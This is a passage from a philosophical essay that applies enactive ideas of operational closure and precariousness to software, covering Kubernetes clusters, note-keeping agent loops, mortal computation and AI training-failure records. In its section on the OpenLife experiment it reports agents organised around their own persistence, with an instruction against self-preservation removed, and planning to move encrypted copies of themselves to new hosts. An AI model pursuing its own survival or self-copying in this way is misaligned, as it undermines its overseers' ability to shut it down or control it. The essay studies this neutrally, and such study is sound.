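The supervisor in the agent's map restarts other programs, and nothing in the map restarts the supervisor. Larger installations use more elaborate software for this work, and some engineers have set it up to restart itself. Kubernetes, an open-source system, runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster and replaces them when they fail. The Kubernetes developers list its main parts in their documentation:

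- The API server handles requests between the other parts.
- The database, etcd, stores the API server's data.
- The scheduler assigns each new program to a machine.
- The controller manager compares what is running with what should be running and orders replacements.
- The kubelet, a program on every machine, starts the programs assigned to that machine and keeps them running.

The control plane consists of the API server, the database, the scheduler and the controller manager. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* describes a common arrangement in which the kubelet starts these four from files on its own machine and restarts any that fail. Users can see them through the API server but cannot control them from there, according to Kubernetes' *Create static Pods*, so the control plane does not decide whether its own programs run. The map therefore has arrows from the kubelet to the control plane but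 none in the other direction. Within the control plane, the scheduler and the controller manager need the API server, which needs the database. Because these dependencies form no loop, pruning removes every process from the map.

*Proposal* (Philips, 2016), a design document for Kubernetes, described a cluster that runs its own control programs in the same way as any other program. If one of them fails, the controller manager orders a replacement and the scheduler chooses a machine for it, both working through the API server. Over any period long enough for replacements to be needed, each of the three enables the other two, so they remain after pruning. This is operational closure in ordinary software, on hardware that other people maintain. The documentation for bootkube, a tool for building such clusters, supports the map, because it lists the loss of all API servers, all schedulers or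 all controller managers as a catastrophic failure. Without a scheduler, for instance, the cluster cannot schedule a new one.

The size of the loop depends on the set-up. When Philips wrote, the database ran outside the cluster, so it enabled the API server but did not depend on the cluster itself. The bootkube developers also mention clusters that run their own database, which makes the database part of the loop.

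The kubelet is a harder case. Philips considered running it inside the cluster too, but saw that there would be "no one around to restart the process if it crashes". In his solution, the operating system would watch for a missing lock file and start an ordinary kubelet, which would relaunch the cluster's own. In another version, the operating system runs the kubelet. The cluster updates it by rewriting its settings and killing it, and the operating system restarts it with the new settings. In that version, the cluster affects the kubelet and the operating system enables it.

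Such a cluster cannot start itself, so a temporary control plane has to launch the permanent one and then shut down. This does not count against closure, which depends on what keeps a network going, not on how it began.

The loop is also hard to restart without help from outside it. The developers of kubeadm, the standard installation tool for Kubernetes, offered this arrangement as an experiment and warned that the cluster would need manual intervention to recover if the machine running its control plane rebooted. In bootkube's version, a separate program keeps local copies of the control programs' specifications, and an administrator can use a recovery command to build another temporary control plane.

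Sidero Labs, the company behind the Talos operating system, adopted the arrangement and later abandoned it. The company's *To self hosted and back again* explains that the controller manager sometimes reported itself ready when it was about to fail. An upgrade could then keep replacing good components with bad ones until the control plane collapsed, and by then the saved copies were bad too. The company went back to files that do not need a working cluster and that an operating-system program keeps up to date. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it fits AWS's advice to soften hard dependencies. In each case, engineers removed the mutual dependence because it made failures harder to repair.

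The term "self-hosted" does not reliably indicate whether a loop exists. Kubernetes developers now use it when the kubelet supervises the control plane from local files, an arrangement with no loop. *GEP-0028*, a proposal for the multi-cluster manager Gardener, uses it for a cluster whose control plane runs on the cluster's own machines. Gardener normally puts the control plane in a different cluster, so the arrows run from the hosting cluster to the hosted one. If two clusters hosted each other's control planes, the loop would run through both, and neither would be closed on its own.

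An AI process that merely runs on a self-managing cluster is outside the loop of processes that enable one another. The cluster restarts a crashed model server, but would keep running without it. The AI process would be part of the loop if its work included repairing the cluster and no person or other program would otherwise do the repairs, because the process and the cluster would then enable each other.

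### False loops and missed ones

Pruning finds loops even in a badly drawn diagram, and the easiest way to get a false one is to give one activity two names. Nisioti and colleagues point out that a language model lies dormant until a program calls it. An observer could use this to list "the computing of this agent's text" separately from the agent loop. The computing stops when the loop stops calling the model, and the loop stops when no text comes back, so the two form a closed set. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet that calls a function to add up a column would be closed while it waited for the total.

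Di Paolo and Thompson don't rule this out, since they leave it to the observer to identify the processes. A sensible precaution is to describe each process without mentioning the others, and to prefer kinds of process known to occur separately. Membranes form in the laboratory without a metabolism, and many of a cell's reactions run in a test tube. The model server also meets this standard, since it serves other customers. Note-keeping is a less clear case, but a person could keep the same file.

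Another mistake is to test different arrows over different periods. Suppose the agent loop crashes whenever its notes are missing, and the supervisor restarts it ten minutes later with an empty file. Over one minute, removing the notes stops the loop, but removing the loop does not stop note-keeping, because the next entry is not due until evening. Over a day, removing the loop does stop note-keeping, but removing the notes does not keep the loop stopped, because the supervisor restarts it. Neither period therefore supports both arrows.

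Processes that run at different speeds can belong to one loop. Montévil and Mossio argue that closure among constraints always combines fast and slow dependence. Their example of fast dependence is an enzyme that cells make quickly and that regulates the much slower hardening of bone. An observer therefore needs to test every arrow on the map over a period long enough for the slowest dependence to show.

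Treating every influence as an enabling relation creates false loops. Chips that work harder give off more heat, the cooling responds, and cooler chips can run faster. Each affects the other, but the cooling would continue if the chips were idle, so only the arrow from cooling to chips belongs on the map. Borderline cases need a threshold. In Di Paolo and Thompson's example of the cell, some reactions might continue without the membrane at a very different rate, yet the map still includes an arrow from the membrane to those reactions. If a large enough slowdown counts as stopping, the observer should say in advance how large, so that she can't add arrows just to complete a loop.

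Because so many decisions are left to the observer, closure may seem to be only a way of looking at a system. Nisioti and colleagues similarly assume that properties such as autonomy and emergence exist only in the eyes of the observer.

The self-managing cluster supports Di Paolo and Thompson's reply that observers choose the processes but not the dependence among them. An observer can miss loops by leaving processes out, but she cannot create one that way. If she lists only the API server and the scheduler, she finds that each enables the other. Adding the controller manager extends the loop to three programs, and no further entry could break it, because the dependence between the first two is determined by what happens when someone removes one of them, not by how many programs she lists.

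The reply works less well when observers divide the same activity differently. If one observer treats the agent loop and its notes as a single process, "the agent", and another treats them as two, the first draws one circle where the second draws two. A single circle cannot satisfy a definition that requires a relation with some other process. Neither observer is wrong about what would stop. They can resolve the difference by comparing lists. If they then adopt the same entries, period and circumstances, the removals will give them the same arrows.

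## Testing whether the processes would stop without one another

A loop on a map shows that each process stops when an observer removes one of the others. Di Paolo and Thompson call a process in a closed network precarious if it will stop or run down without the enabling relations that the network provides. To test for this, the observer has to remove everything else in the network at once, leave all outside support in place, and wait. If that support alone keeps the process going, the process is not precarious.

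Di Paolo and Thompson argue that this condition is not redundant, even though an arrow into a process already means that the process stops without something else. An arrow holds only in given circumstances, and removing a whole network creates new ones. For example, suppose three programs run on one machine. A register program keeps a list of approved programs. A manager shuts down any program that is not on the list and restarts the register program when it crashes. An agent repairs the manager. If only the register program stops, the list disappears and the manager shuts the agent down, so the three programs form a loop. But if the register program and the manager both stop, nothing shuts the agent down, and the operating system keeps it running. The agent therefore belongs to a closed network without being precarious.

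Di Paolo and Thompson concede that every material process is precarious if one waits long enough, so this test needs a stated period, as the arrows do. In a precarious network, each process would tend to stop within that period if the others did not keep it going. Such a system must stay active, and it needs energy and materials from outside because its parts keep failing.

### The trivial loops that the condition excludes

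Varela's formal definition of 1979 equated autonomy with operational closure. Di Paolo and Thompson added precariousness, the condition that the processes would stop without one another, to exclude trivial cases such as a settled cellular automaton. In one such automaton, each cell on a grid takes whichever colour is more common among itself and its neighbours, and every cell is white. Each cell stays white because its neighbours are white, and it would turn black at the next step if someone painted them all black, so the grid is a closed network. But a cell cut off from its neighbours also stays white, because under this rule a colour never fades. It needs only the computer that stores its state, so it is not precarious.

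The Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's cellular automaton, is harder to exclude. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. Four on-cells in a square (a block) keep one another on indefinitely, since each has the other three as neighbours. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that blocks meet both of Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis, closure and a boundary. Blocks also seem to be precarious. If an observer switches off any three cells of a block, the fourth has no on neighbours and goes off at the next step, even though the computer is still running the grid.

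So the precariousness requirement excludes the white grid but, taken literally, includes the block. The result depends entirely on what the programmer decided should happen to a cell on its own. Software raises the same difficulty, since a programmer decides what a program does when the things it relies on are missing.

### Which parts of an AI process survive

In the six-week agent's map of what keeps it running, the only candidate for a loop involving the agent was the agent loop paired with its note-keeping. The table applies the removal test to that pair and to the things people usually mean when they say an AI persists.

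| Process followed | What the observer removes | What happens | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights file readable | Every running copy of the model | It continues | The drive, and staff who copy files off ageing drives |
| Holding data in working memory | The agent loop's activity | It continues while the machine has power and the operating system reserves the space | The power supply, the memory's refresh circuit and the operating system |
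| Agent loop that gets its instructions from the developer | Note-keeping and the notes | It continues | The fixed instructions and the operating system |
| Agent loop that exits when it finds no task in its notes | Note-keeping and the notes | It stops | Nothing |
| The same loop, with a supervisor that only restarts it | Note-keeping and the notes | It starts and exits again and again | The supervisor keeps up the restarts, but no work gets done |
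| The same loop, with a supervisor that also restores a saved copy of the notes | Note-keeping and the notes | It resumes after an interruption | The supervisor and the saved copy |

Stored weights fail this test most clearly. If every running copy of a model stopped tonight, the file would still be readable tomorrow, and nothing the model computes makes the file last longer. Working memory also fails, even though it quickly loses its contents without its refresh circuit. The circuit rewrites every bit in the same way, whether the bits belong to an agent in the middle of a job or to a program that froze an hour ago. The contents therefore depend on the machine, whereas precariousness requires them to depend on the rest of the network.

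If an agent exits when its notes are missing, an outside supervisor that only restarts the program cannot keep it running. A supervisor that also restores yesterday's notes can, but the loop then continues only because of outside support, which is the case that Di Paolo and Thompson rule out. The same applies to cluster managers that run themselves. If the API server and the controller manager disappear, the scheduler keeps running until its own machine fails, and then nothing replaces it. The scheduler is therefore precarious, unless a separate program on the machine holds copies of the control programs and can start them again.

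Two agents could run identical code with identical notes, and only the one whose operator had forgotten to set up automatic recovery would be precarious. This is odd, but Di Paolo and Thompson can accept it because for them enabling relations always depend on circumstances. Better operations therefore make an AI process less precarious without any change to the process itself.

### Stopping by rule and stopping by decay

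One row of the table passes the test. An agent loop and its note-keeping, with no one to restore the notes, are operationally closed and precarious, the two properties that together define autonomy in enactive theory. But two programs of a few lines each can also pass. Suppose each writes the time to its own file every ten seconds and exits if the other's file is more than a minute old. If either stops, the other soon stops too. Hardly anyone would call the pair autonomous, so if the pair meets the definition, either the definition or this way of applying it is flawed.

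Di Paolo and Thompson can defend their account because they treat precariousness as an unavoidable aspect of materiality. A process in a cell naturally tends to stop, and the other processes prevent it from stopping. In the pair of programs, the tendency to stop comes from a line of code. If a programmer deletes that line, either program will run by itself for as long as the machine does, whereas a membrane's tendency to break down can't be removed this way.

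Organisms do contain something like stopping rules. Many animal cells use dedicated molecular machinery to destroy themselves when signals from neighbouring cells cease, so a dependence that works through a built-in death mechanism cannot be disqualifying in itself. But a cell that has lost this machinery still dies if its metabolism stops. The test should therefore consider the dependence that remains once the stopping rule is removed, which is extensive in the cell and absent in the two programs.

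*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. Roughly, these apply to the whole, to its component processes and to its need for a flow of energy. The paper illustrates each with a glider, a pattern of five on-cells that travels diagonally across the Game of Life. A glider breaks up if it runs into the wrong arrangement of cells. Each of the small events that rebuild it one position further on happens only because others have just happened nearby. The philosopher Mark Bickhard's example of the need for energy is a candle flame, which lasts only while its temperature stays above the point at which it can burn (*The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*).

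Beer and Di Paolo argue that each kind of system is characterised by which aspects someone hardwired into its definition from the outset, and which emerge and so fall apart without continual maintenance. In the Game of Life, Conway hardwired the grid, the two cell states and the rule for updating them. A glider does nothing to maintain these, and nothing that happens to it can damage them. Its shape, however, emerges and has to form again at every step. The standard rules leave out energy, so a cell needs none to stay on unless a modeller adds that requirement.

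A programmer assumes that a stored number stays the same until an instruction changes it, and that the processor always moves on to the next instruction. Engineers work to make this true with refresh circuits, error correction and spare machines. Physical decay happens below the level at which the program operates, and other systems deal with it there. At the program's own level, only what its designers left to emerge can fall apart, such as a notes file that the agent has to keep rewriting. An AI process can therefore be systemically and processually fragile, while its thermodynamic fragility belongs to a chip that it does nothing to maintain.

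Di Paolo and Thompson claim that functional terms cannot fully capture precariousness. A modeller can write a decay function that lowers some number at every step. But in a really autonomous system, they say, the conditions that make the function work are themselves precarious, whereas the decay function in a computer model runs just as reliably however much the simulated system has deteriorated.

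### Software without a particular machine

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger uses this gap between program and machine to argue that no algorithm can be an agent in the way an organism is. Jaeger (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that digital computers approximate the universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a device that can carry out any computation once someone supplies the instructions. Engineers separate hardware from software as cleanly as they can so that one machine can run as many different programs as possible. An algorithm then exists as symbols, isolated from the physical details of whatever it runs on.

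A cell has no such separation between hardware and software. Jaeger draws on Pattee's idea of semantic closure, in which the genes encode the machinery that reads them, as if a Turing machine's tape produced its own reading head. The genes are not enough on their own, because a new protein has to fold before it works, and the genes do not encode the folding. Folding depends on the chemical conditions inside the cell, which the whole cell has to regulate. Jaeger concludes that "hardware" and "software" in a cell are two aspects of one process, and that putting an algorithm in a robot body does not give it anything comparable.

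Jaeger's argument explains well why outside support is usually enough to keep software going. If a program will run on any suitable machine, anyone who supplies one can keep it running, and what the program computes normally does not affect how long the machine lasts. But the argument does not rule out precarious programs, because it concerns how software relates to the machine that runs it, and a program can also act on other machines, including those that keep its own machine going. For example, Britain's electricity control centre runs on the power it helps to balance, although hardware and software are as separate in its computers as in any others. The software's output has physical effects on the grid, which supplies the computers with power.

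Some computing researchers have proposed deliberately giving up the separation between software and hardware. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, coined the term "mortal computation" for systems whose learned values are useful only on one particular piece of hardware, so that what the system has learned dies with the hardware. Ordinary weights are immortal in his sense because another machine can load them. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) treats a computation as immortal if it is defined in terms of a processor's instruction set, the list of basic commands that the processor accepts. Chips that differ inside can accept the same commands, so a program defined this way runs on all of them. All other computation counts as mortal.

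Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, report that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times the power of doing the arithmetic on it. A chip that computes inside its own memory avoids most of that energy use, which is its practical appeal. But if the circuits are analogue, each chip behaves differently, and a network that has learned to work with one chip will not simply transfer to another.

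For Ororbia and Friston, being tied to one machine is only part of being mortal. They count a computer as mortal if and only if

1. it has a boundary with its surroundings and an internal structure that models them,
2. it has basic needs on which its persistence depends, such as avoiding overheating, and these lead it to seek resources,
3. it keeps the relevant quantities within bounds, as a body regulates its temperature,
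4. its inference, its learning and the changes in its structure all follow the free energy principle, and
5. its designers developed the hardware and the software together.

They distinguish homeostatic mortal computers, which correct deviations after they occur, from allostatic ones, which also anticipate deviations, and autopoietic ones, which also repair and replicate themselves. Meeting the definition does not guarantee operational closure, because the definition rests on the free energy principle, which Di Paolo and colleagues consider in tension with enactive theory.

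Mortality in Hinton's sense does not guarantee precariousness either. If a mortal chip breaks, everything it learned is lost because there is no backup copy. But if a technician keeps the chip cool and powered, it stays intact even when its computation stops. Precariousness depends on whether the system's own activity prevents hardware failure, and in this case the technician prevents it.

One of Ororbia and Friston's examples, an electrochemical device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask experimented with in the 1950s, comes closer to both. It had a few platinum electrodes in a dish of acidic solution, connected to an electrical source. Threads of iron formed between the electrodes, and current flowed along them because they conducted better than the liquid around them. A thread that carried no current dissolved. So the current kept the thread in existence and the thread provided the path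 for the current, while the source, the dish and the liquid came from outside. The device is very simple, but unlike the two timekeeping programs, its fragility comes from chemistry and can't be removed by deleting code.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, goes further and treats mortal computation as the essence of desire, motivation and value. On this view, simulated "agents" lack real motivation, which predicts failures such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Reward hacking does occur, but it is weak evidence for the theory because it is also likely whenever designers score the wrong thing.

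### Copies, restarts and what counts as the individual

Ordinary AI processes are immortal in Hinton's sense. They may not seem precarious, since an operator can copy a process to another machine or restart it after a crash.

Copying an agent does little by itself to settle whether its processes would stop without one another. Copying the agent's files to a second machine and starting them there produces a second loop with its own notes. If someone deletes the first agent's notes, the first loop still stops, just as a bacterium can starve while its sister cell stays healthy. The six-week job may continue on the second machine, but the job is a different process from the loop.

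Restarting is harder to judge, because the interruption may be short and the agent may resume exactly where it left off. Dormant organisms also resume after a long pause, so a long pause alone cannot show that one individual has ended and another begun. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, note that it is hard to tell whether a dormant cell is still viable. In yeast, some evidence suggests that dormancy turns into death when the cell loses the ability to express its genes. A dormant cell differs from a crashed program, though, because it contains the machinery for its own revival, whereas the program needs something else to start it.

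Restarting a program defeats precariousness if the observer is tracking the job, because outside support lets the job continue after an interruption. If the observer is tracking one run of the program on a particular machine, a restart produces a successor. Enactive theory gives a reason to prefer one choice in any particular case, because it identifies the individual with the closed network itself. If a loop exists only within a single run, the run is the individual, and a restart replaces it. If the loop passes through notes that outlast many runs, the individual consists of those runs and notes together, and it persists through restarts. An observer should not use the run to show that the process can die and then the job to show that it sustains itself.

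The agents in *OpenLife* make this choice unavoidable. Each agent runs on a language model that keeps no memory between sessions. A timer wakes the agent at intervals, and the model then reads files written in earlier sessions, including one that describes who the agent is. An agent named sami rewrote this file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". If sami is an individual at all, it consists of the succession of sessions and the files that link them.

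The agents also developed a plan for surviving the loss of a machine. If the group agrees that an agent's host has died, an encrypted copy of that agent may move elsewhere. If the agents themselves kept this scheme going and depended on it, the rescue would be a process within a larger network made up of the whole group. The test would then apply to that network, although its machines would still come from outside it.

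### Agents that have to pay for their running

OpenLife also tries to give software a stake in its own survival. Atsushi Masumori and his colleagues released six agents onto the open internet in spring 2026, each organised around its own persistence instead of an assigned task, and reported on about twelve weeks of activity. Five used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the sixth, nyx, used a model on a local machine.

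The agents had a budget in place of a metabolism. It started at 600 dollars, every model call drew on it, and the researchers treated running out as death. The budget led the agents to save, wait and change strategy. Early on, a timer woke an agent every five minutes, dozens of times a night. Each waking cost a few cents, so most of a day's budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and later let the agents set it themselves.

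None of the six agents earned enough to keep going before the balance ran out. The researchers say this was because the agents were not yet good at sustained work of their own choosing, and because phone checks and tests for human users blocked software from most ways of earning money online. From 9 May they paid a basic income of 15 dollars a day. On about day 79 sami compiled its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars, the first money any of the agents had earned by itself.

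The agents fail the removal test because of the allowance. For a loop to exist, their activity would have to earn the income that sustains it. If an observer takes away all the earnings, the agents carry on as before, solely on the researchers' money. There was no loop before 9 May either, when the agents ran on an endowment. Spending it more slowly delayed the end but did not replenish it.

Besides money, the agents had support from the researchers, who created their accounts and repaired failures, and from a seventh agent, which applied code changes under human oversight. The researchers also added tools and background processes during the run, often because the agents had asked for them. They removed a standing instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation, and replaced the description "personal assistant" with one of artificial life living in the real world. Self-initiated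 activity then rose steeply, but the researchers accept that they cannot cleanly separate what emerged from what the new wording prompted. They describe parts of the design as steps towards operational closure, but write that "we claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

This restraint is right, but the result does not show that software cannot cover its own costs. The trial was short, it changed as it went along, and it did not use the strongest models now available. One profitable agent would be enough to complete the loop, which none of these six did.

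### Whether a budget can make a process precarious

Suppose an agent wrote, sold its writing, and used the proceeds to pay for the model it runs on. If nobody stood ready to top up its balance, the writing and the income would each stop without the other. This would meet the literal definition of a closed and precarious network. Some doubt remains because people set the budget and can change it.

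McShaffrey and colleagues discuss the same problem in models of cells. Most such models have extrinsic limits, meaning that the modeller picks certain variables and declares the cell dead when one of them crosses a threshold. In one simulation of *E. coli* colonies, a bacterium dies when a hole in its wall exceeds a critical size, which the modellers chose to stand in for the bursting that would follow in a real bacterium. A limit is intrinsic when it comes from the network of processes that keeps regenerating the individual. The glider in the Game of Life has intrinsic limits, because anyone can go through the possible arrangements of grid cells around it and work out from the rules which ones leave a glider at the next step and which ones destroy it, without having to declare any of them fatal.

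By this distinction the budget in OpenLife is extrinsic, because the researchers decided that an agent would die when its balance reached zero. For nyx, little besides this rule tied survival to money, since a model on a local machine will keep computing whatever the counter shows, as long as someone pays for the electricity. The other five agents' dependence on money was more than a simulation, because they incurred real bills. Deleting the budget from the code would not cancel the debt, and a supplier that receives no payment will eventually cut off access.

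A missed payment can stop an agent, but unlike starvation, it does not cause anything to deteriorate. The supplier refuses the next request, while the agent's files stay as they were and the supplier's machines keep serving other customers. If someone pays the bill six months later, the agent can start again and read its notes, whereas food that arrives six months late cannot revive a starved animal.

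*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) defines "synthetic precariousness" by what a system does, which allows engineers to set the stakes. The system must regulate the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. Those conditions must be able to deteriorate or fail, the system's actions must affect how they change, and the changes must shape its later behaviour. The consequences must also fall on the same continuing individual, not merely on an outside score. Chatbots without memory fail this test, and so do personal agents that keep notes between sessions. Several simulations pass. In one of them, DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents lose power every turn, can negotiate for transfers from one another, and shut down permanently at zero. In another, an agent that loses its health may only be unable to act until it revives, so the definition seems generous.

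Chen and Chen also built an agent with a simulated body, which learned how different ways of speaking affected a partner's willingness to protect it. When damage to the body carried over from one encounter to the next, the agent's choice of words affected how long it could last. When the experimenters reset the body each time, the words still influenced the partner but no longer had this effect. So stakes that engineers build in can have real causal effects. But when an agent in such a simulation dies, the program computing it records the death and goes on to the next turn. The agent is a figure inside the program, much like the glider, and the program does not depend on it to keep running.

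Some enactivists would object even to a budget tied to a real bill. According to *Pregnant Agencies*, a paper on the relation between mother and foetus, organisms are precarious mainly because they have to both produce themselves and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, rather than because they decay. Too much of either would destroy the other, so an organism has to keep acting to manage this tension and never resolves it. A bank balance involves no such tension, since an agent can hardly be harmed by having too much money.

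*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* leaves open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock already looks after its battery. It has to drive to get charged and needs charge to drive, so if either process fails, the other soon stops, unless the owner carries the robot to the dock. No rule in its software makes the battery drain. Its wheels and brushes also wear out, and docking doesn't repair them.

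## Separating supplies from upkeep in a data centre

A robot vacuum cleaner gets electricity at its dock, but its owner has to replace the worn brushes. Organisms rely on outside help too, so adding up how much help an AI process receives would reveal little about closure. The kind of help matters more, and there are four kinds:

- Supplies are the energy and materials that a system uses up. A data centre uses up electricity and, if it cools by evaporation, water.
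- Upkeep renews the structures that do the system's work, either by repairing them or by making and fitting replacements. A technician who swaps a failed power supply is providing upkeep.
- Construction builds the first set of structures, such as the hall, the cooling plant and the original chips.
- Design settles which structures there will be and how they fit together.

Construction and design matter less to closure, because it does not depend on how a network began. An animal can be closed even though it did not build its own first cell or choose its genes. In a data centre, though, design continues after the site opens. According to *TrainMover* (2024), which describes software for coping with interrupted training runs, the newest hardware needs frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches and updates to its built-in software. Such bug fixes correct mistakes in the design rather than repair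 wear.

### Why upkeep weighs more than supplies

Montévil and Mossio discuss the heart's architecture as a constraint, from the fibres inside its cells to the arrangement of the whole organ. This architecture channels the chemical energy that muscle cells use up in each beat. It degrades over years, and other structures in the body guide its renewal. Food provides the energy and raw material for renewal but does not determine where new fibres go.

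Under closure of constraints, each structure in a set depends on others in the set for its renewal. Feeding an animal leaves these dependences intact, but taking over the renewal of its heart, blood vessels and enzymes would remove them one by one. Once none remained, the set would no longer be closed, however little the animal ate. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency, likewise ties autonomy to a system's upkeep of its own constraints, not to isolation.

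A system can have closure even if something outside it helps to maintain it. Montévil and Mossio illustrate their definition with five constraints, three of which form a closed set. A fourth helps to maintain those three but depends on none of them, and they treat it as part of the surroundings. A steel pin in a broken leg has a similar role, since it holds the bone in position while the patient's cells mend it. Technicians' repairs would therefore rule out closure in a data centre only if the data centre renewed nothing itself.

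Whether something counts as a supply or as upkeep also depends on the period considered. During one computation, a chip uses up electricity and stays unchanged. Over a decade, an operator goes through chips as an office goes through printer ink, and could reasonably list them among the supplies. But a chip arrives as a finished structure, whereas a cell builds its enzymes from the sugar and amino acids it takes in. Help is better classed as upkeep when an outsider makes a structure that works because of its form. Vitamins blur this distinction because cells also take them in ready-made.

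Supplies still matter. Cruzes (2026) argues in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that electricity, cooling and water now set hard limits on where anyone can run large AI systems. A site stops within minutes or hours of losing power, but may run for years without technicians.

### What fails during a large training run

Operators have published detailed failure records for training, the long computation that sets a model's weights. Most training runs use GPUs (graphics processing units), the most common kind of accelerator. Each GPU computes a share of every step and then waits for the others, so one failed task stops the whole job. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster reliability, makes this assumption. After a failure, the job restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeats the work done since that copy was saved.

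*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Training was interrupted 466 times, including 47 planned interruptions for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to the dataset. About 78 per cent of the 419 unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, mostly in the GPUs and their memory. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and useful training still took up more than 90 per cent of the time.

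A newer paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Meta staff, reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware again caused 78 per cent of them. Faulty GPU computation had been the leading cause, but it fell to 7.4 per cent after Meta began to isolate malfunctioning GPUs aggressively, and GPU memory became the leading cause at 22.9 per cent. Cooling caused 2 of the 678 interruptions. Most interruptions therefore came from parts that broke rather than supplies that ran out, although a power cut that stopped a whole site would count as only one.

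Small clusters fail often too. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, about one every three days. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week during training of the open model K2 on 480 GPUs. Such counts are hard to compare because not all operators define a failure the same way. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports second-hand that ByteDance's recovery system logged 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. Yet the cluster spent 97 per cent of that time on productive training, so most of those failures must have caused very little lost training time.

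### What software mends and what it leaves to people

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from fatal ones, which require the hardware to be reset, repaired or replaced first. It cites estimates that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs.

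Software can do all of the restarting and some of the work needed when a restart isn't enough. NVIDIA's GPUs report faults as numbered codes, which Lablup sorts by remedy. After a contained memory error, restarting the program is enough. An error in the links between GPUs requires resetting the GPU, and a GPU that has lost its internal connection to the server requires rebooting the server. When a fault needs more than a restart, Lablup's software isolates the server and moves the job to a spare one.

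In Lablup's records, 4 of 12 chains of automatic retries (33 per cent) succeeded, compared with 12.5 per cent of manual recoveries. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Twelve chains are too few to establish much, and staff may have handled the harder cases. Automation is no longer unusual, but the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, describes a team that had to queue a new job by hand after every interruption.

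Larger systems also keep working when parts fail. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 for training. They therefore split the job into groups of thousands of GPUs. When one GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training and it catches up later. This raised the share of productive training time from 44 to 80 per cent.

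Kim and colleagues' system, Leto, comes closest to upkeep in the strict sense. A separate program holds the working copy of the model in GPU memory, and main memory holds extra data from which Leto can reconstruct a limited number of lost pieces. A standby process waits on the same GPUs. If the active process dies, the standby takes over the preserved model and Leto launches a new standby. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best existing method.

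The weights in memory are constraints, at least while a finished model is in use, so software that reconstructs them, such as Leto, renews a constraint. But Leto needs a working chip. When part of a GPU's memory fails, the driver (the program that operates the GPU) permanently stops using the affected pages, so the chip keeps running with less memory, even after a restart.

People still do two kinds of work, the first of which is diagnosis. Some chips return wrong results without reporting any error, a fault called silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to this and other numerical problems. They traced the interruptions to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring values among the model's 2 trillion had suddenly jumped. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, Google estimated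 that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

Diagnosing faults doesn't require physical work, though, and software is doing more of it. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that analyses stalled jobs. They tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases.

The second kind of work is physical, and automating job recovery does not remove it. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where software handled most hardware failures and seldom needed staff. How long a broken server stayed out of service still depended mainly on the outside company that serviced the accelerators. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery in systems that serve models, IBM reports hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month on its AI systems, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Having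 a robot fit the new part would make no difference to closure unless the AI process itself helped to keep the robot working.

Spare machines can hide this dependence for a while because they are upkeep that people did in advance. The K2 team kept four spare servers, each with eight GPUs, and swapped one in whenever a server failed. Problems occurred about once a week, so if each had ruined a server and nobody had repaired any, the spares would have run out in about a month.

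Meta's figure of three interventions in 419 interruptions also covers only getting the job running again, so it does not show that the system nearly looks after itself. Automation can remove a faulty server from a job without mending it. The model also played no part in its own recovery. The recovery software would have restarted any other training job in the same way, and it would have kept running if Meta had cancelled this one.

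### How long the machines would last

Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators, 5 per cent of them fail each year, and staff replace each failed one promptly. That makes 500 failures a year, or about one every 17.5 hours.

Two assumptions turn this average into a forecast. The failure rate is constant, so that an old chip is no likelier to fail than a new one, and failures are independent, so that one does not make another more likely. Let N be the number of accelerators a job needs and λ the failure rate of each. The chance that none of them has failed after time t is then

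e^(−Nλt).

For a job that needs all 10,000, Nλ is 500 a year. The chance of running without a failure is about 25 per cent for 24 hours and less than 1 in 10,000 for a week.

If the staff leave and nobody replaces anything, the expected number of working accelerators after t years is 10,000 × e^(−λt). About 9,500 remain after one year and 7,800 after five, and it takes nearly 14 years to lose half. At the same failure rate, the job usually stops within a day, even though most of the accelerators still work.

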